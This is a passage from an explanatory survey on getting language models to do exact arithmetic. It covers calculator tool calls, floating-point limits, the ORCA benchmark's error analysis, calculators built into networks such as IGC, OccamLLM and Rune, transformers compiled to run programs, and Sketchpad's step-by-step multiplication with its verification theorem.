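A model that relies on a calculator can also pass on the calculator's mistakes. Toolformer's filter makes this more likely because it mostly keeps calls whose result helps predict the next few words, which is easiest when those words repeat the result. The training examples therefore teach the model to copy results. Schick and colleagues note that the filter also let some useless calls through, and suggest that these calls may help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly.

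With the GSM8K annotations, the model could not reject the calculator's result, because the software overwrote the model's tokens. Bugs in the calculator lowered the reported scores by less than one percentage point in most experiments.

A model that reads the result before answering could check it. A rough estimate of 75,000 × 6,000 = 450 million would expose a result with a missing digit, but not 460,432,837, which has one wrong digit in the middle. Adding up the digits would catch that error. Both operands in the running example are multiples of 3, so their product and the sum of its digits must both be multiples of 9. The digits of the correct product, 460,422,837, add up to 36, but those of 460,432,837 add up to 37. Such checks catch many errors but not all, and they take extra tokens.

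### Numbers too long for the calculator

Software can also return a wrong result without any bug, because many programs store numbers with limited precision. JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, stores ordinary numbers in 64 bits, with 53 bits of precision. It can therefore store every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992.

The hardest product in Anand's test is well past that limit:

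987,654,321 × 123,456,789 = 121,932,631,112,635,269

At this size, JavaScript can store only multiples of 16. The nearest one is 121,932,631,112,635,264, which JavaScript displays as 121,932,631,112,635,260 because it prints only enough digits to distinguish the stored number from its neighbors. This kind of rounding caused the wrong reference answer in the original test.

The running example is safe because 460,422,837 is far below the limit, as is any product of two seven-digit numbers, which has at most 14 digits. Python's whole numbers have no fixed limit, so Python would compute the longer product exactly. But if the model writes an operand with a decimal point, as in 987654321.0, Python switches to the same 64-bit format and loses the last digits.

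Some calculators also round by design. Toolformer's calculator rounded results to two decimal places, so it returned 0.29 for 400/1400. Multiplying 0.29 by 1,400 gives 406 instead of 400. Strauss and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their models to write exact fractions and never to replace them with rounded decimals.

### Exact answers to the wrong question

A calculator cannot fix a wrong formula, and it may not prevent a rounding mistake made after the calculation. *The ORCA Benchmark*, from the calculator website Omni Calculator, gives a rough idea of how common these errors are. In October 2025, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues gave five chatbots 500 everyday problems on topics such as finance, health and physics, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the website's calculator to the displayed precision.

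| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% |

Herambourg and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by cause. About a third (33.4%) were calculation errors and another third (34.7%) were rounding or precision errors. Most of the rest came from a wrong formula (13.4%), a wrong assumption (11.8%) or a misread input (4.7%).

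Some of their examples show which mistakes a calculator would prevent:

| Problem | Right answer | Model's answer | What went wrong | Would a calculator help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching 5 of 6 balls drawn from 76 | 1 in 520,521 | 1 in 401,397 | Miscounted the possible draws | Yes |
| Body mass index at 180 pounds and 5 feet 3 inches | 31.9 | 31.8 | Found 31.874, then rounded down | No |
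| Area of a six-pointed star with 5 cm sides | 129.9 cm² | 21.65 cm² | Used the wrong formula | No |
| Power lost in a resistor that feeds seven lights | 42 mW | 294 mW | Applied the total current to each light | No |

The five models got 54.5% of the problems right on average. If a calculator had removed every calculation error, the average would have risen to about 70%. Removing every rounding error as well would have brought it to about 85%. The remaining 15% or so would have been wrong mostly because the model had set up the problem incorrectly.

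It is unclear whether the chatbots had tools, because Herambourg and colleagues used each company's own chat interface under standard conditions and do not mention code execution in their method. At least some answers must have come without it, because Python would not have miscounted the lottery draws. The benchmark therefore measures chatbots as people used them in late 2025 and does not separately test models with a calculator.

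The strict scoring also makes the models look worse than they would to most users, who would accept a body mass index of 31.8. Some reference answers are also disputable. When asked for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy weighing 3 kg, DeepSeek assumed that a puppy of that age has reached a quarter of its adult weight and answered 26.32 pounds. The website divides the weight by the age in weeks and multiplies by 52, which gives 57.32 pounds. Both methods are rules of thumb, and the choice between them affects the answer far more than the arithmetic does.

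## How does a calculator built into the network work?

With a calculator built into the network, the model does not have to write a request, as it does for a tool call. Doing the arithmetic is easier than getting exact digits out of the hidden states or putting the result back without disrupting the model's other abilities.

The Integrated Gated Calculator (IGC) of Dietz and Klakow carries out the whole process inside the network. OccamLLM takes its operands from the text, and a project called Rune hands the calculation to Python, so each tests only part of the idea.

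### Earlier arithmetic units

Researchers tried to build arithmetic into neural networks long before chatbots. Mohsenvand's history begins with the Neural GPU, which learned to add and multiply binary numbers longer than those in its training data, and then covers the specialised arithmetic units that followed.

One well-known example is the neural arithmetic logic unit, which Trask and colleagues introduced in 2018. It treats a number as a quantity, not as a row of digits. To add two numbers, it multiplies each by a weight that training pushes towards 1, then sums the results. To multiply, it does the same with their logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For 74,829 × 6,153 this gives:

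11.22296 + 8.72470 = 19.94766

Raising e to that power gives about 460.42 million, but an error of 0.00001 in the sum would change the product by about 4,600. A unit of this kind can keep its percentage error small for products of any size and still get most of the digits wrong.

IGC and OccamLLM avoid the problem by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary exact code and training only the connections between that code and the language model.

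### From question to answer in one pass

Dietz and Klakow inserted IGC after the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They froze the model's 8 billion parameters and trained only the 17 million in the new module. They also tried it after several other layers, and early layers worked best.

| Step | What happens to 74,829 × 6,153 | Does training shape this step? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user's turn ends, and the next token becomes the anchor | No |
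| Reading | The module gathers the operands and the operation from earlier tokens, as probabilities for each digit | Yes |
| Choosing | The module keeps the most probable digit in each place and the most probable operation | No |
| Calculating | Exact code on the graphics chip multiplies the numbers | No |
| Writing | Gates feed 460422837 into the hidden states of the tokens that follow | Yes |

Most add-on modules change the hidden state of every token as it arrives. IGC runs only once, at the token where the chat switches from the user to the model, which Dietz and Klakow call the anchor token. Before that point the question may be incomplete. After "What is 74,829", the calculation is still unknown, so a module trained to answer there would only learn to guess. The software stores IGC's result and reuses it for the rest of the reply.

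The module reads the question using attention, as the network's own layers do. It builds a query from the anchor's hidden state, compares it with the hidden states of the earlier tokens, and gives most weight to the ones that match. This lets it find operands of different lengths in different parts of a sentence. A simpler version with fixed inputs performed much worse.

This step outputs a set of probabilities for the digit at each place in each operand. For the first place of the first operand, it might give 98% to 7, 1% to 1 and 1% to everything else. The module then takes the most probable digit, so small uncertainties have no effect as long as the correct digit ranks first.

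The calculator performs all four operations at once, which lets the graphics chip process a batch of different problems together. For the running example it would compute 80,982, 68,676, 460,422,837 and about 12.16, and the chosen operation determines which result is used.

The last part of the module converts the result into changes to the hidden states of the answer's tokens. Each token needs a different piece of the result, here 460, then 422, then 837. For each token, the module also calculates a number called a gate, which sets how strongly the result affects that token. If the user asked for a poem, the module would still run, but gates close to zero would leave the hidden states almost unchanged.

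### Training around the calculator

Networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the error. The training software uses them to adjust the parameters. This method fails at the calculator. If the probability of the digit 7 rises from 98% to 98.1%, the module still chooses 7, so the product and the error stay the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and the part that reads the operands gets no signal about how to improve.

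Dietz and Klakow therefore gave the reading part an error measure of its own, an auxiliary loss. For each place it is

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct digit)

If the module gives the correct digit a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.51, and at 99% it is 0.01. Computing this loss doesn't involve the calculator, so the gradient reaches the reading part directly. The writing part comes after the calculator and learns from the language model's usual training objective.

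The auxiliary loss requires every training example to come with the correct operands and operation. Software can extract them from a fixed template such as "What is 892 − 8?". For word problems, Dietz and Klakow suggest having the language model annotate its own training text, as in Toolformer, but they did not try this.

During training, the writing part also received the correct result, regardless of what the calculator had returned, so it could start learning before the reading part had become reliable.

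Dietz and Klakow tested whether the blocked gradient was a handicap by building a version with a shortcut that bypassed the calculator, so that ordinary training could reach the whole module. Accuracy varied more between runs and ended lower than with the calculator alone. A version with only the shortcut did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that the shortcut learns faster than the calculator connections, generalises badly and then interferes with them.

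### Aligning digits from the left

The module has a fixed number of places for each operand, so the digits have to go into particular places. On paper, people align numbers from the right, with units under units. Dietz and Klakow found that this layout often prevented the module from learning at all, and that aligning numbers from the left fixed the problem. With ten places, and # for an empty one, the layouts look like this:

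| Number | Tokens | Aligned from the right | Aligned from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12345678 | 123, 456, 78 | 0012345678 | 12345678## |
| 123456789 | 123, 456, 789 | 0123456789 | 123456789# |
| 74829 | 748, 29 | 0000074829 | 74829##### |
| 6153 | 615, 3 | 0000006153 | 6153###### |

Right alignment is harder for the module because Llama 3.1 splits numbers into three-digit tokens starting from the left. With left alignment, the first token always fills places 1 to 3 and the second starts at place 4. With right alignment in ten places, the token 123 fills places 3 to 5 for 12345678 but places 2 to 4 for 123456789. The module therefore needs the length of the whole number to place the first token correctly, and that information is spread over the other tokens.

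With left alignment, each place has eleven options, the ten digits and the empty symbol. The calculator also has to find the first empty place to know whether an operand beginning 74829 means 74,829 or 7,482,900. The exact code can do this perfectly, so the trained part of the module doesn't have to count digits.

This solution suits Llama 3.1 in particular. Dietz and Klakow expect that models with other tokenizers will need other layouts.

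### Results on BIG-bench arithmetic

BIG-bench is a large collection of tests for language models. Its arithmetic part covers the four basic operations on numbers of up to five digits, in plain questions such as "What is 42 divided by 6?". Dietz and Klakow compared IGC with the same Llama model fine-tuned with an ordinary add-on module of equal size, and with published scores for models that were given only solved examples in the prompt.

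| Model | How it learned the task | Overall | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model under 100 billion parameters | Examples in the prompt | 49% | 49% | 69% | 35% | 71% |
| PaLM, over 500 billion parameters | Examples in the prompt | 94% | 94% | 96% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary add-on | Fine-tuning | 70% | 95% | 88% | 22% | 75% |
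| Llama 3.1 8B with IGC | Fine-tuning | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The comparison with the fine-tuned Llama is the most informative about the calculator because both versions had the same base model, number of added parameters and training data. With the calculator, multiplication accuracy rose from 22% to 99%. IGC learned this from 10,000 examples in two to four days on one graphics chip, and runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

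But ten thousand examples is very few for ordinary training. Deng, Choi and Shieber trained their small network on about 80 times as many. The fine-tuned Llama might have done much better with more data, so the gap is mainly evidence that IGC needs less data.

The comparison with the prompted models is weaker. Dietz and Klakow compare their own average score with the best published score for each prompted model, which favours the prompted models. But fine-tuning also teaches the answer format, which a prompted model can get wrong. They point out that some of the prompted models did better with one solved example than with several on the same sums. The prompted models are also old.

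IGC's score is high but not perfect, although its calculator is exact, so the mistakes must come from reading the operands, reading the operation or writing the answer. Small reading errors are enough to explain them. If the module read each digit correctly 99.9% of the time, it would get all nine digits of 74,829 and 6,153 right only 99.1% of the time. Dietz and Klakow attribute the slightly lower score on division to the benchmark's operands, which follow a different pattern from the ones in their training data.

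### How far the result extends

IGC handles numbers of up to ten digits. That is enough for any product of two five-digit numbers, but a product of two six-digit numbers can have twelve. The code could handle results of up to 18 digits with little change, because it uses 64-bit whole numbers, but Dietz and Klakow would have to choose the larger size before training. For even longer results, the code would have to split the calculation into parts. Dietz and Klakow argue that the ten-digit limit matters little in practice, because 99% of the numbers in MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, have four digits or fewer. For numbers over the limit, they suggest that the model treat the result as an approximation or call an outside tool.

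The eleven options for each place do not include a decimal point, so the module cannot take in a price such as $39.95.

Each training example also contained exactly one calculation. Dietz and Klakow say developers can break a longer problem into one example per step, but they did not show a model that uses the calculator several times in one reply.

The module's position after the first layer also limits what it can calculate. The network has hardly begun to process the question there, so the hidden states mostly hold the tokens themselves. That is enough when the operands are in the text, but a question about 74,829 boxes of 6,153 screws with 12,000 screws missing requires subtracting from a product that isn't in the text. The model would have to write the product first and then start the calculator again. Dietz and Klakow tested only simple templates and left word problems for later work.

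The researchers promised to publish their code once a conference accepted the paper. There seems to be no public release and no independent replication, so the 99% figure comes from one group's experiments alone.

### OccamLLM: hidden states choose the operation

Owen Dugan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented OccamLLM at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference. They built it on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, kept both models frozen and called the results OccamLlama. Four components produce each answer:

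| Component | What it does for 74,829 × 6,153 = |
|---|---|
| Decoder | Reads the current token's hidden states from all layers and sets the weights of a small symbolic network |
| Text parser | Finds the most recent numbers in the text, 74829 and 6153 |
| OccamNet, the symbolic network | Applies the operation with the highest probability, here multiplication |
| Switch | Decides whether the next piece of text comes from OccamNet or from Llama |

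An ordinary network layer combines its inputs and passes the totals through a simple fixed function. In OccamNet, these functions are operations such as addition, multiplication, square root and sine. The weights determine how probable each operation is, so setting them amounts to choosing an operation. A small trained network, the switch, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token, and OccamNet's result goes into the text when that number exceeds 0.5.

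OccamLLM is only partly a built-in calculator, because a parser reads the operands from the text instead of taking them from the hidden states. The parser reads the digits exactly, which rules out one source of IGC's errors. But it always takes the latest numbers, which are not always the operands. If someone asks for 74,829 × 6,153 to the nearest 1,000, the latest two numbers are 6,153 and 1,000. The system then depends on Llama writing out the calculation before the switch turns on. In one of Dugan and colleagues' examples, 100 planets were discovered in 1932 and 200 in 1933. Llama first wrote "100 + 200 =", so the parser picked up 100 and 200 instead of the years.

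### Learning the operation from the answer alone

OccamLLM's decoder needs less annotation than IGC, because the training data does not have to name the operation. For each training problem, the software samples 1,000 operations according to their current probabilities, applies them to the operands and keeps the ones that give the right answer. The loss is then:

loss = average of −ln p over the samples that gave the right answer

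p is the probability of the sampled operation. For 74,829 and 6,153, only multiplication gives the correct answer, 460,422,837. If the decoder gives multiplication a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3, and at 90% it is 0.1. Training therefore raises the probability of multiplication in this context. With small numbers, several operations can give the same answer (2 + 2, 2 × 2 and 2² all equal 4), but this rarely happens with random operands.

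The switch did need labels, so Dugan and colleagues trained it partly on sample conversations in which they had marked the tokens where OccamNet should take over, including 43 that they wrote and labelled by hand. Some of these show when Llama should do the calculation itself, such as when adding three numbers at once.

### Perfect on single operations, mixed on word problems

Dugan and colleagues tested single operations on random seven-digit whole numbers, along with roots, exponentials, logarithms, sines and cosines:

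| Operation | OccamLlama | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 44.9% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 100% | 34.4% | 85.6% | 99.5% |
| Multiplication | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Division | 100% | 35.3% | 38.6% | 100% |
| Average of all nine operations | 100% | 14.0% | 39.5% | 99.8% |

OccamLlama missed none of 9,000 problems, so its true error rate on such problems is below about 0.03% at the 95% confidence level. The scoring was more lenient than exact match. A reply counted as correct if any number in it matched the answer, and results with decimals only had to agree to between two and five decimal places. Whole-number products had to be exactly right.

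A second version with two layers of operations could evaluate a short expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 in one pass. It solved 99.9% of one-step problems, 98.2% of two-step problems and 96.1% of three-step problems, compared with 78.1%, 57.8% and 40.2% for Llama 3 8B alone. Dugan and colleagues did not train a switch for this version, so they tested it only on bare expressions.

The one-layer version had mixed results on questions that also need reasoning:

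| Test | Llama 3 8B | OccamLlama 8B | Llama 3 70B | OccamLlama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.8% | 73.5% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| MultiArith word problems | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| MultiArith with larger numbers and decimals | 57.3% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 97.7% |
| MATH401 arithmetic expressions | 60.3% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 89.5% |
| Average of seven tests | 81.9% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 94.6% |

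OccamNet helped a great deal on problems with awkward numbers but hurt performance on GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy. Dugan and colleagues trace part of the drop to phrases such as "5% of this gives", which turned the switch on even though a percentage takes two operations and the one-layer OccamNet can perform only one. They also found that Llama sometimes added extra digits to a number OccamNet had just written, so they made the software put two line breaks and a full stop after every result. On average, OccamLlama 70B's score was within the margin of error of GPT-4o's (94.2%).

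The decoder seems robust. When Dugan and colleagues retrained it on numerical expressions without words, the average over the seven tests fell only from 89.9% to 89.3%. The switch is the weaker component because it has to detect every way a model might lead up to a calculation.

### Rune: reading the calculation from a frozen model

The Rune project, which Videla describes in *Arithmetic Without Numbers* (2026), had a more ambitious goal. Software would find the calculation in the hidden states of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, compute the exact result and write it back so that the model could continue as if it had done the arithmetic itself. The project succeeded in reading the calculation but not in writing the result back.

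Videla deliberately made it hard for the software to read the operands. It could use token numbers and hidden states, but not the text of the question. It took the operands from layer 22, about two-thirds of the way through the network, because Videla considered reading them from their own tokens in an early layer too close to parsing the text. By that standard, IGC, which reads after the first layer, works much like a trained text parser. It can still get sums right this way, but its success is little evidence of whether Llama had prepared the calculation internally.

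Once Rune had decoded an operation and two operands, Python did the arithmetic. Videla tested multiplication, division with a remainder, the greatest common divisor and the least common multiple:

| Operation | Llama alone | With Rune |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.3% | 86.5% |
| Division with remainder | 21.6% | 90.9% |
| Greatest common divisor | 32.8% | 92.2% |
| Least common multiple | 0.3% | 96.9% |

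The hidden states often held the right operands even when the model was about to write a wrong answer. Rune accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, so it could handle 4,829 × 6,153 but not the full running example. Videla replayed 15,558 runs without the forbidden information to check for leaks from the text, and every run gave the same result as before.

Patching experiments suggest that Rune read information that determines the decoded operands. When Videla copied an operand's hidden states from one problem into another, the decoded operand and the final answer changed to match. Only the experiments on division with a remainder included enough problem pairs to meet the standard Videla had set in advance.

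The same method did not recover a single pair of operands on a Qwen model. A method that reads hidden states depends on how a particular model stores its numbers, while a text parser works with any model.

The main failure was in writing the result back, which was no more accurate than making the right next token more probable and disturbed the rest of the reply more. Videla concludes that "a readable variable is not necessarily a writable register". Posch (2026), in *How LLMs Can Be Assisted To Do Arithmetic Correctly*, writes that the attempt "sort-of worked, but was deemed a failure". That is fair given the original goal, but the reading half did work within narrow limits.

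IGC shows that a calculator can write into a model's hidden states, at least on simple templates. Videla changed the hidden state at a single point, whereas Dietz and Klakow trained a module with a gate for each token of the answer. Rune's failure is therefore evidence against simple writes into a frozen model, not against built-in calculators in general.

### Side effects on other tasks

IGC, OccamLLM and Rune all leave the language model's parameters unchanged, which avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do to its other abilities. But a calculator that turns on at the wrong moment can still spoil a reply, as OccamLlama's lower scores on GSM8K show.

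Dietz and Klakow tested IGC on tasks without arithmetic and found no harm, but they give no figures, and those tasks used simple, recognisable templates. For a harder version of this test, Videla wrote 10,200 prompts that should not trigger a calculation, such as one about a reporter who typed "144 / 12" into her notes for a basketball story, and Rune stayed off every time. These prompts came from the project itself, so they may miss cases that an outsider would think of.

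A result from Mohsenvand shows why such tests need to be thorough. An early set of added parameters that taught a small Qwen model arithmetic changed how well it predicted ordinary text by only 0.65% on the usual measure, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test by 16.4 points.

Mohsenvand dealt with this by adding a gate that software sets to exactly 0 or 1:

output = original layer's output + gate × added part's output

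With the gate at 0, the model's outputs matched the original's bit for bit in 2,500 forward passes. IGC's gates don't guarantee an exact match, because training only brings them close to zero.

The network still needs a way to determine when to open the gate. When Mohsenvand relied on the original model for this, it started a calculation in only 80.9% of the cases that needed one. A version trained to start calculations itself raised this to 98.9%. But its gate was open throughout, which removed the protection that a closed gate gives the model, and it scored 5.8 points lower than the original on new GSM8K problems.

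### Building the calculator in during pretraining

Dietz and Klakow propose adding IGC at the start of pretraining instead of afterwards. Developers would mix a small amount of annotated arithmetic into the usual training text. The calculator would run on all the text, but the part that reads its input would learn only from the annotated examples, so the rest of the text would not need annotations.

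Including the calculator from the start of pretraining is expected to have two benefits. A model that pretrains without a calculator learns to guess plausible answers to sums, and has to unlearn this habit if it gets a calculator later. With the calculator in place from the start, it could learn to use exact results to solve longer problems. Training would also push the rest of the network to store numbers in a form that the calculator's reading part can extract, which cannot happen while the language model is frozen.

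The second benefit is plausible because Rune could read Llama's operands but not Qwen's. If both models had been pretrained with the same calculator, they might have learned to present their operands in the same way. The evidence for the first benefit is indirect. Dietz and Klakow cite their shortcut experiment, but the shortcut was a new component trained alongside the calculator, not something the model had learned in pretraining.

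The proposal also leaves practical problems open. In a chat, the end of the user's turn shows when to calculate. Web pages and books have no such signal, and Dietz and Klakow do not say what would replace the anchor token there. The module may also have to move. After the first layer, it can read numbers from the text but not numbers that the model has worked out itself. Deeper in the network it might read those as well, but fewer layers would be left to use the result.

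Developers would also have to fix the number length and digit layout before an expensive training run, while tool calls already give exact arithmetic without changing the network. Nobody seems to have published such a run. A cheaper first test would be to pretrain two small models on the same text, one with the calculator and one without, and compare them on word problems whose later steps depend on earlier results.

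## Can the network itself carry out an exact procedure?

IGC and OccamLLM rely on exact code that their developers attached to a language model. A network can also do exact arithmetic using only its weights, the parameters that multiply the numbers passing through each layer. In March 2026 the company Percepta described a small transformer whose weights make it run computer programs. That October, Mohsenvand trained a small language model to do long multiplication in steps so simple that a computer could check every possible step.

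### A program interpreter in the weights

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that acts as an interpreter, meaning it runs a program one instruction at a time. It has 7 layers and hidden states of only 36 numbers. It runs programs in WebAssembly, a set of simple instructions that programmers can translate code in C and other languages into. The transformer takes the program as tokens and writes the outcome of each instruction in at most five more tokens.

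To compute 3 + 5, the program stores 3, stores 5, adds them and outputs the result. The network writes 3, then 5, then 8, each as four bytes followed by a bookkeeping token. In the same format, the operands of the running example are 4D 24 01 00 and 09 18 00 00, and their product is B5 7E 71 1B.

Four bytes can hold whole numbers only up to 4,294,967,295. The running example fits, but 74,829 × 61,530 = 4,604,228,370 does not, and WebAssembly's 32-bit multiplication would return 309,261,074. An interpreter has the same limit, so a program for longer numbers has to use a larger format or split the numbers into parts.

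### Looking things up in two dimensions

To run an instruction, the network has to find the instruction and the stored numbers it uses in the text. Ordinary attention compares the current token with every earlier one, so the millionth token needs about a million comparisons in each head. Tzamos reduces the number of comparisons to about 20 by restricting each attention head to two dimensions.

Each stored entry has a position j, and the network gives it the key (2j, −j²), which is a point on a curve. To look up position i, it uses the query (i, 1). Multiplying the query by a key gives the score:

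score = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when j equals i. For i = 5, entries 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. The query is a direction, and the highest-scoring entry is the point farthest in that direction. That point always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the points. Software can store the outline's points in order and search them by repeatedly discarding some, which takes a number of comparisons proportional to the logarithm of the number of entries.

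The network takes only the best match, whereas ordinary attention blends all the entries. The best match scores only 1 higher than its neighbours, however large the scores get. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to 16,777,216 (4,096 squared). With these keys, a longer memory therefore needs higher precision, or rounding could make the network pick the wrong entry.

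Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, or at least 6,000 instructions per second at five tokens per instruction. The network also solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running a compiled solver, which is consistent with that speed. Tzamos also claims in the summary that the network can run millions of steps in seconds, but even one million tokens would take about 33 seconds at the reported speed.

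### Compiled, not trained

Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter" but also mentions machinery for generating the weights. Percepta describes its *transformer-vm* repository, released later in March, as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights. *mlx-transformer-vm*, an outside programmer's unfinished port to other software, lists analytical weight construction among the parts still to copy. The weights therefore come from a formula, not from training on examples.

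*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes an early independent check in which an AI system, directed by a software architect, rebuilt the design in a day and a half using only the original post. The rebuilt network had 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters, and its output matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token on every test program. It multiplied by repeated addition, so the running example would take 6,153 additions.

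The same project also tried to train the network from examples. The network learned to fetch both operands but not to add them reliably, and at best got 39 of 50 test runs completely right. In the rebuild, the fast lookup was 35 times as fast as a full scan with 50,000 entries. The speedup came from the scores rising to one peak and then falling. The outline didn't reduce the number of entries, because every point on the curve lies on it.

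Matching an ordinary interpreter on test programs is still only evidence from a sample. A later version, documented in oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, has 55 instructions, including multiplication, and its fastest form runs 67 to 126 million steps per second. That leaves 8 to 15 nanoseconds per step, too little to multiply out the full weight matrices, so this form presumably performs only the operations that affect the result. *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, another rebuild, has 258,000 parameters and needs custom code for its attention.

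### Why not use an ordinary processor?

A processor can run the same WebAssembly program directly, at billions of instructions per second, and get the same answer. The language model would still have to write the right program, so running it inside a network doesn't prevent the model from choosing the wrong calculation. Tzamos's network also doesn't do the rest of a chatbot's job. Tzamos suggests pairing it with a general model but does not demonstrate this.

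*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer with suitable weights can act as a general computer if its output is fed back in as input. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extended this to an 8-layer transformer that supports 22 instructions and executes each one in a single forward pass. In its usual form, Loom works with 8-bit numbers, from −128 to 127. Multiplying two of them takes 24 steps of about 10 milliseconds each on a gaming graphics card, or roughly a quarter of a second. Turkcan also wrote an ordinary interpreter that runs programs without the network. It gives identical results on all the tested programs and serves as the fast mode for interactive demonstrations.

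Tzamos argues for keeping the calculation inside the model because every step then appears in the model's own text, while a tool returns only a result. According to the report on the rebuild, the choice probably depends on whether developers want to train the rest of the model through the calculation. Such training is hard because picking the best match is an all-or-nothing choice that blocks the training signal, and Dietz and Klakow's calculator also blocks it.

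*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) describes a network trained with a smooth approximation that is gradually sharpened into an exact lookup. Each key and query is a string of 64 values, each 1 or −1, and the attention head returns the latest earlier entry whose key matches exactly. Software can store the entries in a dictionary, so a lookup takes about the same time however long the text is. Brösamle proves that such a network can simulate an ordinary computer by writing out steps, and that an ordinary computer can simulate the network with a fixed amount of computation per token.

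Brösamle's larger models of this design, with up to 834 million parameters, predicted text about as well as ordinary transformers around half their size. Brösamle tested text prediction and recall rather than arithmetic, so it remains unclear whether a language model could learn to run exact calculations this way.

### Sketchpad: three cells at a time

Sketchpad uses training instead of compiled weights. Mohsenvand started from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 0.8 billion parameters that reads text and images. Separate software, called the runtime, lays out the calculation on a grid of cells, each blank or holding one digit. At each step, the model gets the name of an operation and a picture of three cells. In one forward pass, it outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. The runtime writes the digit and the carry on the grid and shows the model the next three cells.

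The model gets neither the question nor any earlier step, except for what those three cells contain. The running example takes 56 steps. At step 33, the calculation has reached the 1 in 6,153, and the running total from the digits 3 and 5 is 3,965,937. The next steps are:

| Step | Operation | Three cells | Digit | Carry | Next operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Multiply | 8, 1, carry 0 | 8 | 0 | Add |
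| 34 | Add to the total | No carry, 8, 6 | 4 | 1 | Multiply |
| 35 | Multiply | 4, 1, carry 0 | 4 | 0 | Add |
| 36 | Add to the total | Carry 1, 4, 9 | 4 | 1 | Multiply |
| 37 | Multiply | 7, 1, carry 0 | 7 | 0 | Add |
| 38 | Add to the total | Carry 1, 7, 3 | 1 | 1 | Multiply |

In step 33 the model multiplies the 8 in 74,829 by the 1 in 6,153. In step 34 it adds the resulting 8 to the 6 in the ten-thousands place of the total, which gives 14, so it writes 4 and carries 1. After it does the same for the 4 and the 7 in 74,829, four more steps finish the row and move to the 6 in 6,153. Each digit of 6,153 takes 14 steps, with a multiplication and an addition for each of the five digits of 74,829 and four steps at the end. In general, multiplying an m-digit number by an n-digit number takes n × (2m + 4) steps, or 880 for two 20-digit numbers.

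The original Qwen model gave the right outputs for only 12 of the 2,446 possible combinations of operation and cells, which Mohsenvand calls views. Mohsenvand then added 10.2 million parameters, 1.2% of the model's size, and trained them directly on the list of views and their correct outputs.

### Why 2,446 checks cover every length

The number of views is small because each cell can hold only a digit or a blank. For instance, a multiplication step has 11 possibilities for the first digit, 10 for the second and 10 for the carry, for a total of 1,100 views.

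| Operation | Views |
|---|---|
| Add a column of a sum | 242 |
| Multiply two digits and add a carry | 1,100 |
| Add a digit of the product to the running total | 440 |
| Finish a row and choose the next digit | 13 |
| Subtract a column | 242 |
| Estimate a digit of a quotient | 400 |
| Lower an estimate by 1 | 9 |
| Total | 2,446 |

Longer numbers need more steps but no new kinds of view. For example, nine sums of 4 to 1,024 digits used only 202 of the 242 views for addition.

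Mohsenvand's main theorem is that if the model is right on all the listed views, it is right on every calculation of any length. If a calculation went wrong, it would have a first wrong step, and everything on the sheet before that step would be correct. The three cells at that step would therefore form one of the listed views, and the model is right on all of those, so the step can't be wrong. Conversely, a mistake on any view that calculations actually reach would make some calculation go wrong.

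Division is harder to fit into three cells, because each correct quotient digit depends on the whole divisor. Mohsenvand uses a classical method that estimates the digit and then corrects it. For 4,100 ÷ 59, the first step is to divide 410 by 59. Dividing the leading 41 by the leading 5 gives an estimate of 8. But 8 × 59 = 472 is more than 410, so the subtraction ends with a borrow, and the model lowers the estimate to 7. Since 7 × 59 = 413 is also more than 410, the model lowers the estimate again, to 6. Where necessary, the model first multiplies both numbers by a small factor, chosen by the runtime, so that the estimate is at most 2 too high.

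### Why tests can't do this for chain of thought

The theorem applies only if the model uses nothing but the three cells. With chain of thought, the model also reads the text of its earlier steps, which grows with each step. It might therefore pass every test and still make mistakes when the text gets longer.

Mohsenvand proves this by constructing such a network. Its task is trivial: it has to keep writing the same symbol. One part of it always favours the right symbol, with a lead of R over the others. Another part, a single attention head, pushes the wrong symbol by

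push = 4Rk / (eᶜ + n)

Here n is the number of tokens after the first, k is the number of those that signal a new step, and c sets how strongly the head attends to the first token. In a long text, about half the tokens signal a new step, so the push approaches 2R and overtakes the lead. A large enough c can delay this by any length. If the longest test has 100 tokens, Mohsenvand's choice of c makes eᶜ equal to 305. The network then passes every test and makes its first mistake at step 152, when the text is 311 tokens long. Longer tests don't help, because for any set of tests, some value of c lets the network pass them all.

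This means that testing alone can't rule out such a flaw, not that real reasoning models contain one. A proof from the weights that earlier text never shifts the scores enough to change an answer would still provide a guarantee, and Mohsenvand also proves a version of this result.

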